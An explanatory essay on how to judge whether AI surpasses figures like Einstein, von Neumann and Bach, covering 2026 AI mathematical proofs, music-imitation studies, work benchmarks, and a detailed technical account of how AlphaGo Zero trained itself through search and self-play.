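So far the results are weak. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. The model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about the lift, and the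 model did no better.

These failures are weak evidence about the best current systems, because the historical models are so much smaller. When Levine and colleagues showed their models examples of Python code and asked for new programs, the correct answers were all one-liners or small edits of the examples. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. To run Hassabis's test on something like a 2026 model, a developer would have to find a way to train it on much less text. Perhaps the test should partly measure this ability to learn from less text, since Einstein read only what one person can read in a lifetime.

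In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail for a deeper reason. Zahavy distinguishes deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, from induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and argues that general relativity came from neither. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions from themselves. He needed abduction, the invention of a hypothesis to explain what he saw. Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions once it had them, but calls it "structurally incapable" of making the jump to them.

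An experiment that Zhang describes gives this some support. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of one law, it had a different, wrong law for each system. This is a telling failure for a model trained on orbits, but it falls far short of showing that no language model could form the right hypothesis, especially one that can run calculations and discard ideas that don't work. "Structurally incapable" is a strong claim, and the 1911 test is interesting because it could refute it.

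### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI systems have meanwhile answered questions that defeated the best living mathematicians. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The equations describe the flow of a fluid such as water. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

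∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ**u** + **f**,  ∇ · **u** = 0

Here **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and **f** is any outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth out the flow.

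OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The difficulty was to do this without simply making the force **f** infinite. In the solution, the other terms of the equation grow enormous but cancel so precisely that the force left over is smooth.

About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean. If every agent had worked the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. The effort looks more like a large, fast research institute than a single von Neumann, which fits the collective standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI.

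People directed much of the work. OpenAI's researchers picked the problem and assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. They moved more agents onto the problem after an early success with the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They also used a tool to combine the most useful findings from different groups and passed these back to the agents.

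The agents also started from work by human mathematicians. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built blowups by adding together an infinite series of well-behaved flows. The combined force was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions, and fixing this was the remaining step. In Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were following the same strategy with AI help, and Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

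A result in theoretical computer science owes less to an existing human strategy. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, or matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*,  permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger matrices, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of *n*! products, where *n* is the number of rows. With 20 rows, that is about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs around *n*<sup>3</sup> steps, or 8,000 for 20 rows. The conjecture was that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it eventually exceeds *n*<sup>*k*</sup> for every fixed *k*.

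According to Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least exp(*c* · (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>) operations for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since *n*<sup>*k*</sup> equals exp(*k* · log *n*), the Anthropic bound is *n* raised to the power *c* · (log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. That exponent grows without limit, which settles the conjecture, but very slowly. With *c* = 1, it is about 2.4 for a matrix with a million rows and reaches 10 only at around 10<sup>434</sup> rows. The best known method takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> operations, which is far more than either bound.

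According to Zhang (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford added that the more famous P versus NP problem will still need new methods.

Von Neumann worked on the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the vectors of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. A rotation in ordinary space, for example, moves most lines but keeps its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space keeps some smaller closed subspace within itself, apart from the one that contains only zero. In the 1930s von Neumann found, but did not publish, a proof for an important class called compact operators. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model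 Claude with a counterexample to the general statement, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that month by the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

It is now hard to deny that the best AI systems can outperform leading mathematicians on well-posed problems with checkable answers. Specialists who badly wanted the answers to these questions had worked on them for decades without success. Human help with Navier–Stokes reduces the AI's share of the credit for that result, but it doesn't mean that the three results were luck.

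The AI systems solved three problems that people had already posed and made famous. Von Neumann's reputation rests largely on a different kind of work. He decided that conflict between rational players deserved a mathematical theory, and he chose the axioms of the space in which Claude found its counterexample.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for physics, sorting discoveries into new solutions and capabilities, new equations and laws, and new mathematical frameworks. It gives AI examples of solutions, such as protein folding, and of equations, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter. For frameworks, where the human examples include calculus and field theory, it gives only a question mark. The paper was published in July, before the autumn's proofs, but a blowup in nineteenth-century equations would still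 count as a new solution.

The line between these kinds of work is blurry, as Shalyt and colleagues concede. The first exact description of a black hole was only one solution of Einstein's equations, yet it changed how physicists understood the whole theory. Similarly, the methods in the VP ≠ VNP proofs may turn out to matter more than the theorem. Mullainathan saw real conceptual progress in an AI system's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, because the system introduced some small new abstractions. He also thought it mostly combined ideas already in the literature. Most human mathematicians do that too, although von Neumann did more at his best.

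### What it would mean to beat Bach

A composing program could imitate Bach, please listeners more than he does, or change music as he did. Most experiments have tested imitation because it is the easiest to test.

In an early listening test at the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard three pieces in Bach's style: one by Bach, one by the music theorist Steve Larson, and one by David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence. The listeners thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

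Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen (2017) ran a larger test of their program DeepBach, which used neural networks to write chorales (hymn tunes harmonised in four voices). DeepBach learned from about 350 of Bach's chorales. Given a melody, it filled the other voices with random notes, then repeatedly replaced each note with one that better suited its neighbours. More than 1,200 people, many of them trained musicians, heard short extracts and guessed whether Bach had written them. They attributed about half of DeepBach's extracts to Bach, compared with about three-quarters of Bach's own.

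An imitation test can show that a program has matched Bach in some respect, but not that it has surpassed him. A perfect imitation would have scored the same 75% as Bach. A later program that scored 85% would sound more like people's idea of Bach than Bach does, but that would be no evidence that its music is better. Extracts of a few seconds also leave out most of what makes a long fugue hard to write.

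Later tests have mostly used popular songs, comparing AI music with ordinary professional music. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Each person heard three tracks and judged whether AI had made them, and 97% failed. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who misjudged even one track counted as failing. Still, a person who tossed a coin for each track would pass 12.5% of the time, and only 3% passed, so people were not simply guessing. At least one of the tracks must have fooled most of them, but three tracks are too few to conclude much about AI music in general.

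Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) used a better design in *Echoes of Humanity*. They paired human songs with songs that ordinary users had made using Suno, a commercial music generator, and asked listeners to pick out the AI song in each pair. Listeners did little better than chance when the pairs were random, but they were right about two-thirds of the time when the two songs were similar in style. Many said they had relied on the voice or on flaws in the sound. So people could still hear a difference in 2025 when the songs were similar, although the difference often had little to do with composition.

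Testing whether listeners can tell AI songs from human ones doesn't show which they prefer. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country song downloads, but this took only about 3,000 sales because few people still buy downloads. A fair test of preference should hide who made the music, because *AI Composer Bias* (Shank et al., 2023) found that listeners like music less when they believe an AI composed it.

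Even a clear win in a blind test might not show that an AI had outperformed Bach. Porter and Machery (2024) gave non-expert readers poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. The readers rated the AI poems higher on average. Porter and Machery suspect this is because the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand. If they are right, the result is better evidence of what the readers liked than of whether ChatGPT surpassed Shakespeare. Bach could well lose a similar vote to a pleasant song, and might have lost one in 1737. Experts would be harder to win over, but they could also misjudge Bach, as the Leipzig council and Scheibe did despite knowing something about music.

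A blind test can't measure whether a work changes music, because that depends on what other musicians do afterwards. Mozart and Beethoven both studied Bach's fugues and wrote differently as a result. An AI composer would show the same kind of influence if musicians took up its techniques because they found them useful, which could take decades.

A musical version of the 1911 test, in which a model trained on music written before Bach is asked to compose, would not avoid this problem. An examiner can compare a model's answer with the equations of general relativity. But a model that wrote superb music quite unlike Bach's would neither match the historical result nor clearly fail, so someone would still have to judge the music.

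### How broad are the best systems?

AI is furthest ahead of people in mathematics, and it is also strong in software. Genewein and colleagues list feats from 2026 such as translating Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafting repairs. Computers can check much of this work, as they can check proofs.

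The best bots now forecast about as well as professionals. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the people led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20. Events settle each question, so the scoring isn't open to dispute, but a tie with good professionals falls well short of the "far exceeds" standard.

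Ordinary paid work is harder for AI. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. Judges compare each AI result with a human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

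That is very fast progress, but the best of these models still did worse than the freelancer on almost six projects in ten. The freelancers are competent professionals, not the leading figures in their fields, so even a score of 100% would not establish superintelligence. Von Neumann would presumably have done badly on the animation projects, and Bach on nearly all the projects. A superintelligence would have to beat von Neumann at mathematics, Bach at composition and the best animators at animation, although no human has ever come close to doing all three.

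## How did AlphaGo Zero teach itself to play Go?

AlphaGo Zero consisted of a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. The search used many of these estimates to look ahead, and it usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had found, so the next search started from better estimates. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure in the 2017 paper.

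### One network with two outputs

The network takes a position *s* and returns a policy and a value:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*)

The symbol *θ* stands for all the network's parameters. The policy **p** is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value *v* lies between −1 and +1, and a value of 0.2 means the player to move should win 60% of games from that position.

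The neural network's input is 17 grids of ones and zeros, each 19 × 19. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last shows whether Black or White is to move. The network needs the earlier positions because Go forbids some moves that recreate one, and it needs to know whose turn it is because White gets extra points.

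The first layer computes numbers for each point from the 3 × 3 patch around it. Each later layer of this kind reaches one point further in every direction, so after 18 layers a number for one corner can depend on a stone in the opposite corner. The network in the three-day run had 39 such layers, followed by one branch for the policy and another for the value.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo used two separate networks. Silver and Hassabis write that combining them made training and evaluation more efficient. When Silver and colleagues trained both designs on the same self-play games, the combined network was slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who won, and it played better Go. They think this is mainly because the shared layers must represent the position in a way that suits both tasks.

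### How the search chooses what to examine

AlphaGo Zero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the promising ones. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a legal move leading to another position. The search runs many simulations, each of which starts at the root, follows branches until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, and adds that position.

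For every move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, the search keeps four numbers:

- *N*(*s*, *a*), the visit count: how many simulations have gone through this move
- *W*(*s*, *a*), the total of the values that those simulations returned
- *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average value, which is *W* divided by *N*
- *P*(*s*, *a*), the prior: the probability that the network gave the move before any search

At each position on the way down, the simulation takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, where

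*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The sum under the root is the total number of visits so far to all the moves from that position. *Q* reflects what the search has learned about a move, and *U* is a bonus that favors moves with a high prior and few visits. The bonus grows slowly while the simulations try other moves, so the search eventually returns to a neglected move. The constant *c* sets how much the bonus counts. Silver and colleagues do not give its value, but they tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run.

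Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run ten simulations from it. With *c* = 1, an illustrative value, the scores are:

| Move | Prior *P* | Visits *N* | Average *Q* | Bonus *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The bonus for the second move, for example, is 0.3 × √10 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.32. The next simulation takes the second move, although the network gave the first move twice the probability. Eight visits to the first move have greatly reduced its bonus and produced only a modest average.

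After the second move, the opponent plays next, and the simulation applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, with values counted from the opponent's side. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The probabilities in **p** become the priors of the new branches, whose other three numbers start at zero. The search then passes *v* back up the path. For each move on the path, it adds one visit, adds the value to *W* and recalculates the average. The sign of the value flips at each step because a result that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

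If the new position is worth 0.5 to the player at the root, the second move's *W* rises from 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to 0.9, its *N* from 2 to 3, and its *Q* from 0.2 to 0.3. Its score rises to about 0.55, so the next simulation follows it again. If the new position were worth −0.5 instead, *Q* would fall to about −0.03 and the score to 0.22. The next simulation would then try the third move for the first time, because that move's score is now 0.33.

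Many earlier Go programs, including the first AlphaGo, also estimated a position's value with a rollout, a fast game played from that position to the end. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts and relies on the network's estimate, except when a simulation reaches the end of a game and the rules determine the result.

### From visit counts to a move

In self-play, the search ran 1,600 simulations for each move. It then turned the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

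*π*<sub>*a*</sub> = *N*(*a*)<sup>1/*τ*</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*b*)<sup>1/*τ*</sup>

Here *τ*, the temperature, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most visited move. Suppose the three moves in the example finish with 280, 1,300 and 20 visits. At *τ* = 1 the probabilities are the shares of the visits, about 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01. At *τ* = 0.5 the formula squares the counts, and the second move's probability rises to 0.96. As *τ* approaches zero, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1.

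Visit counts are more reliable than the averages, because a move visited only once can have a high *Q* by luck. A move gets 1,300 visits only if its average stays good while the search examines many replies to it.

After AlphaGo Zero plays a move, the resulting position becomes the new root of the search tree. The search keeps the part of the tree below that position, with all its counts, and discards the rest.

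### What the network learns from each position

Each position from a finished game gives a training example with three parts: the position *s*, the search probabilities **π**, and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from these targets:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖<sup>2</sup>

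The first term is the squared error of the value. The second is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. It is the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the network's probability, with the sign reversed. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by 0.0001, a constant unrelated to the *c* in the search. This term discourages large parameters, which helps to stop the network from memorising chance features of particular games.

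In the example, suppose the network had given the position a value of 0.2 and the player to move won, so *z* = 1. The value term is (1 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64. With natural logarithms, the policy term is

−(0.175 × log 0.6 + 0.8125 × log 0.3 + 0.0125 × log 0.1) ≈ 1.10

and the loss is about 1.74, plus the penalty on the parameters. Most of the policy term comes from the second move, which the network gave 0.3 and the search gave 0.81. If training changed the network's probabilities to 0.5, 0.42 and 0.08 and its value to 0.3, the loss would fall to about 1.35.

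Even if the network's move probabilities matched the search's exactly, the policy term would be 0.53, because the search spread its probability over more than one move. The value of 0.2 may still have been right, even though the player won. Over many games, the squared error is lowest when the value equals the average result, which is 0.2 if players win 60% of games from positions like this one. The squared error then averages 0.96, compared with 1.6 for a value of 1.

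### The training run

Playing, training and testing ran in parallel. The best player so far generated the training data by playing against itself in iterations of 25,000 games. The three-day run included 4.9 million games, which at about 150 moves per game required more than a trillion simulations.

AlphaGo Zero trained on batches of 2,048 positions drawn at random from its latest 500,000 games. Each iteration replaced only a twentieth of these games, so the network kept seeing positions from earlier iterations. It also trained on rotated and mirrored copies of positions, since these changes to a Go board don't affect the game. The run used 700,000 batches, or about 1.4 billion positions.

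After every 1,000 batches, the new version of the network played 400 games against the current best player, both using 1,600 simulations per move. If the new version won more than 55% of the games, it became the best player and generated the self-play games from then on. The margin reduced the chance of promoting a version that had just been lucky. If the games were independent, a version of equal strength would win more than 220 out of 400 only about 2% of the time.

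For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1, which made its probability of choosing a move proportional to how often its search had visited that move. After that, it almost always played the most visited move. If it had done so from the start, it would have kept producing similar games and might never have discovered that another move was better.

It also added noise to the priors at the root of each search:

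*P*(*s*, *a*) = 0.75 *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + 0.25 *η*<sub>*a*</sub>

The *η*<sub>*a*</sub> are random numbers that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the total on a few moves. An unvisited move might have a prior of 0.01 when the leading move's score is 0.5. With *c* = 1, its bonus exceeds 0.5 only after 2,500 visits to the other moves, so a search of 1,600 simulations might never examine it. If the move draws *η* = 0.2, its prior rises to 0.0575, and 76 visits are enough. A bad move with a raised prior usually loses this advantage once the search examines the replies, because its *Q* falls.

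To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. This could have hidden its mistakes, since a resigned game doesn't show whether it could have been won. The team therefore switched resignation off in 10% of games and used them to set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games AlphaGo Zero could have won.

People chose the design of the network, the size of the batches and the other settings, but nobody intervened once training had started.

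### Why the loop makes a better player

The search can improve on the network because it checks the consequences of a move. In the example, the network gave the second move a probability of only 0.3, but the positions that followed were good, so the search spent 1,300 simulations on it. Training then raises the probability the network gives to that move and to similar moves in similar positions. The next search starts with better priors, so it spends fewer simulations on weak moves. Its results are also more reliable because the network's value estimates at the edge of the tree are better.

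The first AlphaGo used search mainly to choose moves in matches. AlphaGo Zero also used it throughout training, and later experiments suggest that this is where search helps most. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* studied MuZero, a successor that learns its own model of its environment, on Atari games, 9 × 9 Go and several other tasks. Search helped more by producing learning targets and generating data than by improving the choice of moves after training.

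Search and imitation alone would not be enough. The search relies on the network's values, so if the network misjudged a type of position, the search could repeat the mistake and training could reinforce it. Training the values to match the game's result, *z*, helps correct such mistakes because *z* comes from counting the board under the rules of Go, regardless of what the network predicted. This signal is scarce because a game of 150 moves gives 150 sets of search probabilities but only one result, which all 150 positions share.

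The result of each game also helps to explain how training could start from random parameters, when the network's moves and values were meaningless. Even a random game ends with a score. Near the end most territory is settled, so the winner is fairly easy to predict from the stones, and the network can learn to judge such positions first. Searches that reach these positions then choose slightly better moves a little earlier in the game. The results of those games are better evidence about earlier positions, so the network gradually learns to judge those too. Silver and colleagues do not analyse this stage in detail, but they report that after three hours the games focused mostly on capturing stones, as beginners' games do.

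### Policy iteration

AlphaGo Zero's training loop is a version of policy iteration, an algorithm that Ronald Howard described in 1960. Policy iteration alternates between evaluation, which calculates how much reward the current policy earns from each state, and improvement, which changes the policy to choose the actions that look best according to those values.

A building with three rooms shows how it works. From room A, a visitor can leave with one coin or go to room B. From B, the visitor can leave with nothing or go to C, where the only option is to leave with three coins. The starting policy is to go from A to B and then leave with nothing.

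| Policy | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from A to B, leave from B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave from A, go from B to C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Go from A to B, go from B to C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After the first evaluation, B is worth nothing, so in A, leaving with one coin looks better than going to B. In B, going to C looks better than leaving. The second evaluation raises B's value to three coins, so the visitor should now go from A to B. After a third evaluation, no choice can be improved.

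No number in the table ever goes down from one policy to the next. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to define a policy improvement operator as a procedure whose new policy earns at least as much as the old one from every state, and more from at least one state unless the old policy was already optimal. Choosing the action with the highest value in every state meets this definition when the values are exact. If making the new choice once and then following the old policy earns at least as much as the old policy from every state, then making the new choices every time does too. A finite problem has only finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so repeating the procedure must eventually reach the best one.

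In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy, and the results of self-play games are used to evaluate it. Silver and colleagues call the method *approximate* policy iteration because it cannot keep a table of values for every Go position. Instead, training fits one network to both the improved moves and the game results, and the network then estimates the values of positions it has never seen.

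### When the loop can fail

The guarantee no longer holds when the values are approximate. If the network overrates the positions after a bad move, the search sends more simulations there, and the resulting policy can be worse than the old one. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that AlphaZero, which uses nearly the same search, improves its policy as long as the search's value estimates are accurate enough.

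Looking further ahead makes the method depend less on these estimates, because more of the decision is then based on the rules. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning With Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2023) proves that a form of policy iteration that estimates values from sampled play, as AlphaZero does, converges if it looks far enough ahead. This supports the general approach but does not establish that 1,600 simulations are enough in Go.

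Oren and colleagues instead change the improvement step to allow for errors. Their method shrinks the apparent advantage of an action by the factor

*r*<sup>2</sup> / (*r*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>2</sup>)

where *r* is the typical size of real advantages and *e* is the typical error in the estimate. If the two are equal, an apparent advantage of 0.4 counts as 0.2. The method improved overall performance in experiments that included chess and Go on a 9 × 9 board. It still rests on assumptions about the errors, for instance that they are as likely to be too high as too low.

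Even with exact values, the search can miss the best move. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing a move at random with those probabilities yields 0.2 on average. A search limited to two simulations that uses them on the two most probable moves never examines the third. It then picks one of the first two and gets 0, so the search makes the player worse.

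Real programs can fail in this way too. Danihelka and colleagues trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, where a player has up to 82 moves to choose from, and it failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move. An earlier paper, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), helps explain why. It shows that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate a compromise between choosing valuable moves and staying close to the network's probabilities. According to Danihelka and colleagues, this approximation is poor when there are few simulations.

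Their alternative adds a separate random number to the logarithm of the network's probability for each move, then examines the moves with the highest totals. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the move with the highest total a fair random draw from the network's policy. After the search, the program adds a bonus that increases with each examined move's value and picks the move that now has the highest total. If this is a different move, it must have a higher value than the first, because only the bonuses have changed the totals. The choice is therefore at least as good on average as a draw from the network's policy, provided the values are correct.

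In the three-move example, the third move is now among the two candidates about 49% of the time. With a large enough bonus, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.49. The modified MuZero learned 9 × 9 Go with only two simulations per move. The original search works well with many simulations, and AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 to choose among at most 362 moves, far outside the range in which MuZero failed.

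Another weakness of self-play is that a new version can beat the previous one without being better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to rock again. Each new player would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test by winning every game against the last, yet the third replacement plays exactly as the original did. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's training progressed smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier researchers had warned about. The search is a likely reason, because it looks for the opponent's strongest replies, which makes the network less likely to learn to rely on tricks that work only against weak ones. The 2017 paper does not test that explanation by training without the search.

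Finally, policy iteration in the three rooms updates every room each time, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned only from positions in its own recent games. These are a tiny fraction of all possible positions, the ones that a player with its style tends to reach. The network may judge very different positions badly, and the 55% test would be unlikely to reveal this because both players in the test had learned from much the same games.

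## How strong did AlphaGo Zero become, and where does such mastery fail?

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random parameters. The famous 100–0 score comes from the three-day run, but a larger network trained for 40 days reached the highest rating.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks in the network | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
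| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Opponent in the final match | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero won without more hardware than the earlier versions it played. It ran on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), as Master did, while AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, used 48 TPUs across many machines.

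Silver and colleagues also held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move, which gave these Elo ratings:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master is 327 points, which predicts a score of

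1 / (1 + 10<sup>−327/400</sup>) ≈ 0.87

or 87 wins in 100 games. The actual 89 wins, in a match with two hours per player, fit this well, since chance alone would typically shift the total by three or four. (The 2017 paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would give only 69%. But it also equates a gap of 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, and that is true only with 10.)

A 100–0 score gives only a rough minimum for the gap in strength between two players. A player with a lead of about 600 Elo points wins about 97% of games and would still win 100 in a row about once in 20 attempts, so the score alone can't show whether the lead was about that size or much larger.

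### What made the difference

AlphaGo Zero had a much better network than AlphaGo Lee, so its 100–0 win can't be credited only to learning from self-play instead of human data. To measure how much the network mattered, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games and gave each the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plainer layers with residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The gap between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero is 1,446 points. Gains from one experiment may not carry over exactly to another, but the network design probably explains a large part of the lead.

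For a cleaner comparison, DeepMind trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human moves in games from the online server KGS. This network predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves in a separate set of games. The AlphaGo Zero network from the three-day training run predicted 49.0%, and the one from the 40-day run predicted 51.3%. The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

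AlphaGo Zero's network was also better at predicting who had won those professional games. Its mean squared error was 0.177 after three days, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. Predicting even odds for every game would give an error of 0.25. One sentence in the paper's main text has this comparison reversed, but the table is clear. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore agreed less with the professionals about moves but judged their positions better, which makes sense if some of the disagreements were the professionals' mistakes.

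However, the human-trained player only imitated and never practised. Master is a better guide to whether human games do harm, because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. Master lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, but the paper does not give Master's training time, and no two runs differed only in whether they started from human games. The results therefore show that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go, but it remains uncertain whether they held Master back.

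Search made the largest measured difference. Without it, the 40-day network played its most probable move, and its rating was 2,130 points lower. It was still a strong player, with a predicted score of about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which did use search. Its rating predicts less than one win in 200,000 games against AlphaGo Zero with search.

### What it learned, and in what order

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily. After 19 hours, its games showed recognisable strategy, including an understanding of influence, territory and "life and death" (whether an opponent can capture a surrounded group). In a game from hour 70, several battles took place at once, and White won by half a point.

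Silver and colleagues also tracked joseki, the standard sequences that players use in the corners. Ten hours into training, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours, the sequence it played most often was an early invasion of the corner, which is also common among professionals. It later switched to a variation that professionals had not known.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in its training. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group that has only one way to escape, and the chase zigzags across the board. The group is captured if it reaches the edge and survives if it runs into a friendly stone. Human beginners learn this in one of their first lessons. Silver and colleagues don't explain the delay. One plausible reason is that the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. A person who knows the pattern can trace the diagonal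 to see whether that stone matters, but the program's search may have to follow one line of play for dozens of moves to find out.

### The human knowledge that remained

The title of the 2017 paper says "without human knowledge", but the paper itself lists the knowledge of Go that the program received:

- **The rules.** The search used them to find the legal moves, work out the position after each one and decide who had won. Training games stopped after 722 moves if they had not already ended.
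- **A scoring method.** Training used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which counts a player's stones plus the empty points that only that player's stones can reach. Under the usual human rules, players must settle which stones are dead, and a beginner's game may stop long before that is clear.
- **The shape of the board.** The network's input was a 19 × 19 grid.
- **Symmetry.** The program treated rotated and reflected positions as equivalent, and always described the board from the point of view of the player to move.

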